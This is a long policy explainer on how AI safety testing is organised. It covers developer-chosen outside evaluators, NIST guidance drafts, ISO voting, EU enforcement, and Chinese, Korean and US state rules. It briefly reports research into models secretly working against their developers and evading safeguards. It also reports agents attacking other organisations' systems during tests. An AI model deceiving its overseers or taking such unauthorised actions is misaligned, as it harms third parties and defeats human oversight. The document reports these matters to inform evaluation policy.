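Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

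This is probably better access than a government tester gets from querying a finished model. But the company chooses the assessors, and the Associated Press notes that companies can limit assessors' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asked the agency what role government testing has left if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that government testers don't depend on the company for income.

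### Is voluntary access enough?

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to Britain's record. According to CEPA, the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, and companies trust it partly because it hired staff from leading AI labs. The institute published its evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week of getting access, and few regulators work that fast. A company that shares a model willingly is also more likely to help testers use it properly.

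The arrangement proved fragile in September, when the institute went without a model that American organisations were already using. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust", but neither that partnership nor the institute's skill and reputation secured access, because others made the decision.

A British law might not have helped either. Parliament could require developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there. To get access, Britain would have had to block sales of Anthropic's other products unless it could test Mythos 5.1, and so risk losing those products. The EU could make that threat more credibly because its market is much larger.

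The case for a legal right is stronger in the United States, where a law could also limit the government. Such a law could set deadlines, require the government to publish its reasons and let companies appeal, none of which the June order provides. After the export order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

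But Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* predicts that Trump will be an obstacle, because he opposes binding AI regulation and can veto bills. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. After the November elections, the Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A right of access would also achieve little without a larger budget for CAISSI, because the agency needs staff to run the tests.

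### Should the United States test first?

US officials said they wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous until someone fixes them, and each additional organisation that holds the model gives spies another place to steal it from. These risks make a short American head start reasonable.

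The handling of Mythos 5.1 fits this argument less well. Private American organisations had the model from 1 September, while UK AISI still lacked it more than three weeks later. If the aim was to limit the number of holders, it seems strange to leave out a specialist government institute in an allied country. Defenders of the delay could answer that the American organisations needed the time to find and repair their own flaws. In that case the government could set a date for allies to get access, and the 30 days in its own order would be an obvious limit.

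Delay is also a risk for the United States, because the British institute is much better funded than CAISI and may find a weakness that the Americans miss. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that the two bodies could work in parallel on American models too.

### Could licensed verifiers do the work?

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body licensed to check whether an AI system meets set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists several American laws and bills that would create IVOs.

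| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Who approves verifiers | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | Government Operations Agency | Nothing, as using a verifier is optional |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, with a pilot of up to five verifiers | Department of Consumer Protection | Nothing, but verified companies can use the result as evidence in civil cases |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | Attorney General | Nothing |
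| Great American AI Act | Draft in Congress | CAISSI | Audits of frontier models twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Department of Commerce | Assessments every six months for very large developers |

Licensing alone would not solve the problem of access. Kalkar and colleagues describe developers who withheld details from outside evaluators or gave them very little time. They propose that a verifier state in advance what evidence it needs, and that an arbitrator with binding powers settle disputes. If evidence is still missing, the verifier should be able to report an inconclusive result, so that a company gains nothing by hiding information. Each finding would apply only to the version tested, which is sensible given how much Mythos improved between April and May.

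Money and personal ties are harder to deal with. Kalkar and colleagues want a common fund to separate those who pay from those who evaluate. They also warn that qualified evaluators are few and often share social circles and views about AI risk with the companies' staff. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, so they have an interest in it, although much of their paper discusses its weaknesses.

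Private verifiers seem best suited to finished products such as recruitment software, where they could examine an employer's records as well as the model. They are less suited to hacking and weapons tests, because they would normally have no access to the NSA's classified benchmark or to intelligence about what attackers are trying to do.

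## How does a government write a safety assessment standard?

Licensed verifiers would need agreed methods, because otherwise two verifiers could test the same recruitment software in different ways and reach opposite results. An agency such as NIST can ask the public for comments and then publish such methods as its own guidance. It can also contribute to an international standard, which usually takes longer but gives other countries a vote on the text.

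### From a need to a finished guide

NIST (2026) lists terminology, testing methods and risk management among the areas that urgently need AI standards. Agencies often settle the terms early because testers who mean different things by "evaluation" cannot follow the same instructions. On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft that defines and classifies attacks on AI agents and the defences against them, so that later standards and guides can share a vocabulary (NIST, 2026).

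To write NIST AI 800-2, the guide to automated benchmark tests, CAISI's staff drew on their evaluations with American AI companies and on NIST's research into measurement. They published the first draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, anyone could email a marked-up copy or a list of bullet points. CAISI asked what was missing or wrong, which practices were established and which were still emerging, and when other kinds of test would be more useful.

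The agency then revises the text, sometimes more than once. NIST took comments on the first draft of its AI Risk Management Framework until the end of April 2022. It took comments on a second draft until 29 September, and a workshop followed in October, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft*. NIST published the finished framework in January 2023, about ten months after the first draft. It also published a second draft of NIST AI 800-1, its guide on the misuse of AI models, and took comments until March 2025, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024).

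### What NIST AI 800-2 recommends

The draft is mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, whether they work for a developer, a company that uses AI or an outside evaluator. It has a glossary and three sections. The first covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, the second covers running the tests, and the third covers analysing and reporting the results.

If a bank followed the draft to compare two models for answering mortgage questions, it would first write down what it wants to measure. It would then look for a benchmark that measures this and is unlikely to have been in the models' training data. When designing the test, it would consider whether the comparison is fair, whether the results hold outside the test, the cost, and whether the settings let each model perform well. It would also look for bugs, since a faulty scoring program can make a good model look bad.

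If one model then scored 84% and the other 81%, the bank would calculate the uncertainty in those scores before calling one model better. NIST AI 800-3, a companion document, covers statistical methods for doing so. The bank would also share the details of the test and limit its claims to what it had measured. For example, it wouldn't claim that a model gives sound financial advice because it scored well on mortgage questions.

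NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective but expects them to be particularly useful to organisations short of time, money or expertise.

### What commenters asked for

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University ask NIST to treat reliability as a goal of testing alongside ability. An agent with a 70% success rate might always fail on the same tasks, which a company can then give to a person. If it instead fails on different tasks each time, the company cannot predict which ones to take away from it. In their own tests, the researchers found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

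They ask NIST to recommend running every task several times, rewording the instructions, and asking the agent how confident it is. They want reports to include the worst failures as well as the average, because deleting a database is worse than putting an answer in the wrong format. They also want evaluators to release transcripts of what the agent did.

NIST's draft already includes parts of the Princeton proposal, but as options. It lists the number of attempts per task as a setting that evaluators can adjust to balance cost against uncertainty, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Cost is a serious objection to the Princeton proposal, because five runs of a test cost about five times as much as one. The researchers distinguish between agents that work alone and agents that a person supervises. As a compromise, NIST could recommend repeated runs mainly for agents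 that work alone, since nobody checks their mistakes before they take effect.

Eighteen civil rights and civil society organisations responded to NIST's draft in a joint letter, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Alliance had tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas depending on their race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure, because a well-run test of the wrong thing will still miss discrimination. People who checked the raw data also found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

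The groups want evaluators to check for disparate treatment, such as a system giving different answers to identical requests from people of different races. They also want checks for disparate impact, where a system leaves one group worse off even if it applies the same rule to everyone. They ask for benchmarks for housing, lending and employment, a role for legal staff in designing tests, and advice on what to do when a test reveals harm.

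Several of these requests ask NIST to "require" something, which it cannot do in voluntary guidance. Monitoring a system after launch is also outside the scope of a guide to benchmark tests. But NIST could easily advise evaluators to record whether a benchmark can detect discrimination. The political conditions are less favourable, because the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its Risk Management Framework.

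In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons asks NIST to consider readers without technical training, because insurers, certifiers and regulators increasingly rely on results from tests they did not run.

Nobody outside NIST can yet say which of these requests will succeed. In June 2026 NIST still offered only the first draft, and no revision seems to have come out by early December. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments, although NIST has published an overview of responses to another of the centre's requests for information. A small budget and changes of director may have slowed the revision, but the centre has continued to produce new drafts. On 24 November NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in which it asks for comments on a guide to measuring uplift.

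Other countries are already using the unfinished text. The International Network's testing guide, which Singapore AISI (2026) published in July, builds on it and refers readers to it for advice on testing agents. A government can therefore influence testing abroad with a first draft, before responding to any comments.

### Building a test with the TEVV-Athlon framework

NIST AI 800-2 covers one type of test. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, draft, August 2026) describes how an organisation can combine several types to answer its own questions. As in a decathlon, an AI system goes through several events, such as a benchmark or a trial with users. These events, along with tools such as an answer key or a questionnaire, produce data on "blocks". The blocks relate to the concepts that the organisation wants to measure, such as accuracy.

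Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. An invented example shows how they might work for a city housing office that wants a chatbot to tell residents whether they qualify for help with rent:

1. **Articulate and organise.** The office writes down the decision it has to make, which is whether residents can use the chatbot without a caseworker. It involves caseworkers and a lawyer as well as programmers.
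2. **Define and construct.** The office decides what to measure, and chooses events and tools that will produce the data.
3. **Apply and measure.** Staff run the events and record the results.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** Staff work out what the results mean for the decision and what the tests left out.

| Block | Event | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The chatbot answers 200 questions from closed cases | The caseworkers' decisions, as an answer key | 184 correct (92%) |
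| Equal treatment | It answers 100 questions twice, with only the applicant's name changed | A program that compares the answers | 9 pairs of answers differ |
| Usefulness | 30 residents use it to prepare an application | A check of the documents they bring | 21 bring the right ones (70%) |

Even with 92% accuracy, the chatbot could do harm if, say, 12 of the 16 wrong answers told eligible people that they didn't qualify. They might never apply, and the office wouldn't find out. The nine differing pairs could mean that the chatbot discriminates by name, or just that it gives inconsistent answers. Staff could test this by asking each of the 100 questions twice with the same name. If about nine pairs still differ, the chatbot is probably inconsistent, but if none do, the name is the likelier cause. In either case, the office might let caseworkers use the chatbot and check its answers, but not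 open it to residents yet.

Marks, an adviser on risk and compliance, likes that there is no standard list of tests because organisations easily turn such lists into paperwork. He notes that NIST warns about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. A developer that optimises its chatbot for a benchmark can raise the score without making the chatbot more useful.

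But with this flexibility, two cities that choose different events cannot compare their results, and a vendor could choose events that its product is likely to pass. The framework therefore seems better suited to a buyer deciding about one system than to a regulator comparing many. NIST took comments until 6 October 2026.

### How countries vote on an international standard

Much of the international work on AI standards happens in SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. The British Standards Institution represents the United Kingdom. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, represents the United States and runs SC 42's secretariat. NIST can send experts but has no vote of its own. Companies, universities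 and agencies agree the US position in an American committee.

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' shared rulebook, a standard normally goes through these steps:

1. A national body or committee proposes a project. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must support it, and several must promise experts.
2. A working group of experts whom the national bodies have nominated writes the text.
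3. Countries comment on a committee draft, and the group revises it until there is broad agreement.
4. National bodies have 12 weeks to vote on a "draft international standard".
5. If the text still needs technical changes, they vote again on a final version, with eight weeks to decide.

Each country has one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 32 participating countries vote and nine of them object, the draft fails because 28% of the votes are against, even though 72% are in favour. Abstentions do not count, and neither do objections without technical reasons.

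Standards projects follow a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months from approval to publication. That is slow for AI testing, given that OpenAI's latest model defeated UK AISI's hardened network much sooner than the institute had expected. A standard that fixed a set of test questions could be outdated by the time it was published, while one that set out procedures would last longer. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems and does not set pass marks for models.

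### What zero drafts try to speed up

People who talk to NIST about AI standards say they need them quickly but also want a wider range of people involved, which takes time. In a pilot project, NIST therefore does some of the work before a committee starts. It chooses a topic with public input, publishes an outline, and turns it into a "zero draft", which it revises after further comments. It then submits the text to a standards organisation as a proposal for a new project. The committee would start with a detailed text that people who cannot attend its meetings have already had a chance to influence.

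NIST chose two of its four initial topics to draft, according to *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, slides by the project's lead, Dunietz. One draft covers public documentation for AI models and datasets, and the other covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST set aside measures against the risks of AI-generated content and a common set of terms for the parts of AI systems, but may return to them.

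The TEVV draft is meant to provide a general framework for planning tests, without prescribing particular methods. NIST wants it to fit with ISO/IEC's current and future standards on AI testing. NIST published an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, and asked for comments by 12 September 2025. At the end of July 2026, the outline was still the only version. NIST released a first full version of the documentation draft that month, with comments open until 16 September.

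NIST's zero-draft pilot has not yet been shown to save time. The project page dates from March 2025, so the first full draft took about 16 months. If a zero draft took 20 months and cut a committee's work from 36 months to 24, the standard would arrive eight months later. The real difference could be smaller, because ordinary proposals also need some preparation. Even if the process takes longer, it may be worthwhile because more people can take part. However, NIST warns that committees will probably change the drafts, and people who only commented on the zero draft would have no part in those changes.

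### Who shapes the standards?

Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, write that metrics are always partial and open to dispute. If so, the people who write a testing standard help decide which harms count. In the housing example, an office that tested only accuracy would not learn whether the chatbot treats people differently based on their names.

Companies have a large influence on these standards because they have the models, the computing power and most of the professional AI testers. CAISI based NIST AI 800-2 partly on its work with leading American AI companies. The draft concentrates on what models can do, while commenters wanted more on discrimination and unreliable behaviour, the findings most likely to cost a company money. This gap is consistent with companies steering standards away from awkward subjects, but the draft's narrow scope could also explain it, and CAISI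 explicitly asked commenters what was missing.

Business groups answer that standards have to work in practice, and that the people who build the systems know what works. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) supports "industry-led, consensus-based standards" and praised NIST's zero drafts as inclusive. Companies' practical knowledge is a good reason to include them in the work, but not a sufficient reason to have them lead it, because housing lawyers and tenants' groups know more than AI developers about how discrimination happens.

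Civil society groups can easily take part in NIST's work, since a comment requires only an email. The Fair Housing Alliance ran its own evaluation before commenting, which few small organisations could do within 60 days. Taking part in ISO/IEC work is harder because it takes years of meetings, and ISO charges for copies of most of its standards, so outsiders may have to pay even to read the result. NIST's zero drafts reduce the burden only until the committee takes over. Public money for independent experts would help more, because it would let them stay until the final vote.

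NIST could also make its process easier to check. It says that submissions on the zero drafts become part of the public record and that it may release comments on the TEVV-Athlon framework, but it has promised neither for NIST AI 800-2. If it published the comments and briefly explained what it accepted and rejected, readers could see whether companies' requests succeed more often than those of civil rights groups.

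Governments also compete for influence. In an ANSI summit keynote, Schlenoff of NIST quoted Microsoft's argument that investing in NIST would help the United States shape approaches to AI governance "that underpin growth for American AI". CAISI's mandate to oppose burdensome foreign regulation gives other countries another reason to suspect that American technical proposals serve commercial interests.

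ISO's voting rules limit any one country's power, since the United States and Luxembourg each have one vote and a quarter of the voters can stop a draft. But a country can gain a lot of influence by supplying a good text before the vote. The International Network's members built on NIST AI 800-2 without any vote at ISO, probably because it was detailed, free and already available. A government that dislikes American influence over AI testing would therefore achieve more by publishing a better draft than by voting against NIST's.

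## When does a safety assessment become a legal duty?

A company that sells recruitment software can ignore NIST's guides and ISO's standards without breaking the law. An assessment becomes binding in one of three ways:

- A law requires it.
- A law presumes that companies comply if they follow a particular standard. They may still ignore the standard, but then they have to prove compliance in another way.
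- A buyer writes it into a contract.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act counts a system as high-risk if it has a use that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring or education, or if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check under EU law, as many medical devices do.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment. For recruitment software, the provider does this itself, checking that it has a working quality management system and that its documentation covers the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It then signs a declaration and takes legal responsibility for it. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition may need an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body.

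Medical device makers go through the usual device approval, which now includes the AI requirements. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid the outside assessor if they follow harmonised standards. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, manufacturers can avoid the assessor only if they also apply standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI requirements. If a standard is missing, a manufacturer may therefore have to pay for an outside assessment.

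The regulation postponed the high-risk duties because the standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce them. The duties now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

Systems already on sale when the duty takes effect have longer to comply. A company that first sells its recruitment software to private employers in November 2027 can keep selling that version without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch just before the deadline. The exemption will probably matter less for software, which changes often, than for machines that stay the same for a decade.

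### Why the EU's standards are late

The European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the high-risk requirements. After they publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it matches the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity applies only from then.

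A post on adamleonsmith, a Substack newsletter, blames the delay on the complexity of the work, a tight timetable and the size of the committee, one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation. Some of the Act's requirements also had no international standard to build on.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a shortcut, which their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. If the public enquiry on a draft ends positively, they can skip the formal vote that normally follows and leave any comments for the next version. They also planned a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that these measures could undermine consensus. A mistake reported during the enquiry could also stay in the first edition. If the European Commission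 then cited that edition, companies following the faulty text would still get the presumption of conformity.

The first standard, EN 18286, seems to have gone through a vote after all. CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records one that closed on 11 June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard came out in July and took legal effect on 14 October.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), EN 18286 sets requirements for defining, running and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. Following the standard helps a recruitment software company show that it is well organised, but not that its software ranks applicants accurately.

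The presumption gives a committee outside government considerable influence over what the law means in practice, so it matters who is on the committee. The European Ombudsman took up a complaint about the standardisation process, including the transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the committee.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

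The evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act does not define these. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that this leaves developers to decide what the duty means while experts still dispute the methods.

The Code of Practice is more specific. Its safety chapter requires evaluations to have three qualities:

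- Internal validity means that the result is correct for the test itself. A bug in the scoring program would undermine it.
- External validity means that the result holds outside the test. A model that fails to hack a simulated network because of a tight token limit may succeed when an attacker spends more.
- Reproducibility means that others who use the same data and methods get consistent results.

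Under the code, signatories are also expected to bring in independent outside evaluators in most cases. Signing the code does not give them the presumption of conformity that complying with a harmonised standard does.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, said in November that developers of very capable models must have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That goes further than Article 55, which requires evaluations but does not say that outsiders must run them. A developer that has not signed the code could contest the requirement to use outside experts.

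### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also interview companies' staff, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. The same report says the Office was hiring 38 more people. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

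In late August the office sent its first formal requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides into two sets. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

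A request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and a company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In extreme cases, it can restrict a model or order its recall.

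In early November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had attacked other organisations' systems during tests, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies do report incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Even under a duty to report, companies can't report what they don't know, so the office has good reason to examine how they monitor their agents.

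The Commission plans to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly starting in December or January, according to anonymous Bloomberg sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Act has exemptions for research, but the sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers.

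The EU therefore has stronger powers than Britain but has done less testing publicly. UK AISI has published results on specific models within days, while the AI Office has not yet published an evaluation of its own.

### China's filing system

In China, rules that took effect in August 2023 require a security assessment before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company tests the service itself or hires a tester, then submits the results to the provincial cyberspace regulator, which can try the service with its own questions. The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, publishes a list of approved services, which included 302 by the end of 2024.

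China's standards committee for cybersecurity set the pass marks in a 2024 technical document:

- Reviewers check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. In a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should.

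Like ARIA's test packets, the last requirement stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. The document also advises companies to update the questions monthly.

The risks, which are mainly about content, include material that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of business secrecy and infringements of personal rights. A service can pass the assessment without anyone testing its hacking ability.

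A national standard based on the document has applied since November 2025. Its number begins with GB/T, which marks a recommended standard. Mandatory standards, such as the 2025 standard on labelling AI-made content, begin with GB alone. But companies have good reason to follow a recommended standard if the regulator uses it to judge their filings, which makes it close to binding in practice.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

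South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires operators of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and send the results to the science ministry. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so a system trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would trigger safety duties in the EU but not under this part of the Korean law.

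A second group of duties covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Operators need a risk management plan, human oversight and records of what they did. They only have to "endeavour" to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, but Korean public bodies must give preference to products that have been assessed this way, which gives companies that want to sell to them a commercial reason to do the assessment.

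The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that neglects its risk assessment first gets an order to correct this and risks a fine only if it ignores the order. For a large developer, the order and the publicity probably matter more than the fine.

### Audit laws in US states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with the EU which found that the law's main categories, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in the AI Act. Developers could therefore have to report the same event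 in California but not in the EU, or the reverse.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days.

Neither law makes developers hire an outside auditor, and using a verifier under California's SB 813 is optional. California will also keep a register of auditors. Illinois's SB 315, however, requires annual audits of frontier developers from 2028.

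The value of such audits will depend on the standard auditors use. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework would have to pass a company whose framework is vague. Testers and standards bodies have two years before the first audits to agree on a more demanding standard.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Who tests | What the company must show | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
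| EU, high-risk systems | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Usually the provider, or a notified body for many products and some biometric systems | Risk management, good data, accuracy, human oversight and quality management | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training, or a Commission decision | The developer, outside evaluators under the code, and the Commission if it chooses | State-of-the-art evaluations, reduced risks and incident reports | The same fine, and restriction or recall of the model |
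| China, generative AI services | A public service that could influence opinion | The provider or a hired tester, then the regulator | Pass marks for training data, answers and refusals | Suspension of the service |
| South Korea, large systems | At least 10²⁶ calculations in training | The operator | Risk assessment and a system for managing risk | 30 million won |
| New York, frontier models | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and annual revenue above $500 million | The developer | A published safety framework and incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

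### Duties that come from a contract

A buyer can require a safety assessment before the law does. A city buying recruitment software in December 2026 could require the supplier to follow EN 18286 and to provide the results of a discrimination test, a year before the AI Act requires an assessment. The Commission has published model clauses that public buyers can copy into such contracts.

The US federal government also sets requirements through contracts. A July 2025 order by President Trump requires agencies that buy language models to include terms on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A supplier that breaks these terms can lose the contract and be charged for removing the model. The order sets principles but no test, so each agency has to decide what evidence is enough. The checklists from GSA and CAISI could help with this.

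A contract binds only the parties that sign it. A supplier will change its product for a large ministry but rarely for a small clinic, though the clinic still benefits if the supplier sells everyone the version it improved for the ministry.

### Do binding rules freeze immature methods?

The main argument against binding rules is that testing changes too fast for law. El Filali and Bedar note that a benchmark can now go from nearly impossible to too easy within months, and that detailed rules would quickly become obsolete. For example, a law that named UK AISI's hardened test network as the official test would have needed amending almost at once.

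Companies often don't use assessment methods that nobody requires. SemiAnalysis found that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. Yet by the end of 2024, hundreds of services had passed China's compulsory content tests. This suggests that companies focus on what the regulator checks, although some may also test privately.

Binding duties on developers are also rare. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. These figures come from a working paper, and counting provisions gives minor rules the same weight as important ones.

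A legal duty does not guarantee compliance. The AI Act already required training-data summaries when the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed ones.

A law can require testing and leave the method to a document that is easier to change, so the choice between law and flexibility is less stark than this debate suggests. The EU takes this approach with the phrase "state of the art" and the Code of Practice, and China does so with monthly question updates. This gives companies room to choose easy tests, but a regulator can limit that by running some tests of its own. The Commission's planned test environments may therefore matter more than additional rules.

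## How is a safety test itself checked?

A regulator that runs its own tests can still reach the wrong conclusion if the tests are poor. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST AI 800-2. It gives outside evaluators checks for each stage of a test, from choosing the questions to storing the records.

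In an invented example, a hospital group wants to know whether a language model can warn its staff about dangerous combinations of medicines. It hires an evaluator, who finds 805 questions on the subject.

### Choosing the questions

The evaluator begins with construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Multiple-choice questions about pairs of medicines measure whether the model knows which pairs are dangerous. On a ward, the model would also have to find the medicines in a long, untidy patient record. The Network advises evaluators to measure such skills separately, because a combined score would not show which one the model lacks. Evaluators should also read some of the questions themselves instead of relying on the benchmark's description.

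The next problem is contamination, which NIST limits in AITE by keeping the data secret. An evaluator who has to use public questions, such as those in a published pharmacy exam, could write a few dozen new ones in the same style. A score of 90% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones would suggest contamination, unless the new ones are harder.

The questions also need a suitable range of difficulty. If every leading model scores 97%, the test is saturated, meaning it can't show which model is best. A test on which they all score 3% has the same problem. A human baseline helps with interpreting the scores in between. For example, a model's score of 80% is less impressive if the hospital's own pharmacists score 95%. The baseline needs enough pharmacists, because if only three took the test and all had a bad day, the model would look better than it is.

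### Checking the grader

Software can easily mark multiple-choice answers, but free-text advice has to be read. Evaluators often use a second language model, called a judge, to mark it against a written marking scheme. The Network advises them to compare the judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample.

Suppose the judge accepts 172 of the model's 200 answers, or 86%. Pharmacists mark 50 of the same answers and accept 40, while the judge accepted 43 of those 50. The judge accepted 3 more answers in 50 than the pharmacists did, or 6 percentage points, so a better estimate of the model's score is 86 − 6 = 80%. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference builds on this idea and also calculates how much uncertainty the small human sample adds.

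The agreement rate alone can mislead. If the pharmacists reject 10 of the 50 answers, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 80% of the time and misses every bad answer. The evaluator should therefore count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately.

Automatic marking can also change what a test measures, because evaluators tend to choose questions that a machine can mark. The hospital might test only whether the model names the dangerous pair, when it also needs an explanation clear enough for a tired nurse to act on.

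### Getting the best out of the model

Elicitation can go wrong in two ways. A clumsy prompt makes a model look less capable than it is. But an evaluator who tries 50 prompts and reports the best score has probably found a prompt that happens to suit those questions.

To prevent this, the Network recommends dividing the questions into three sets that do not overlap. The hospital's evaluator could use:

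- 5 questions for trying things out by hand
- 600 for tuning the prompts and settings
- 200 for the final result, which the evaluator doesn't look at before then

As a starting point, 70–80% of the questions go in the tuning set and 20–30% in the final set, though the tuning share can be smaller if the benchmark is very large. The Network's guide describes tuning on the final set as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

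The evaluator also has to make sure that the model is working properly. Some providers run a compressed version of a model, which can change its answers. A quick comparison with the developer's published scores, like the one CAISI made before testing GLM-5.2, can reveal this. When comparing two models, the evaluator should score both the same way, but may give each the prompt that suits it if the aim is to find out what each can do.

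### Results outside the test

To give the test external validity, the evaluator should make some questions as untidy as a pharmacist's real ones, which might contain abbreviations and leave out the dose. Even a realistic test can't cover everything staff will ask, so NIST argued in a March 2026 report for monitoring AI systems in real use as well as testing them before release.

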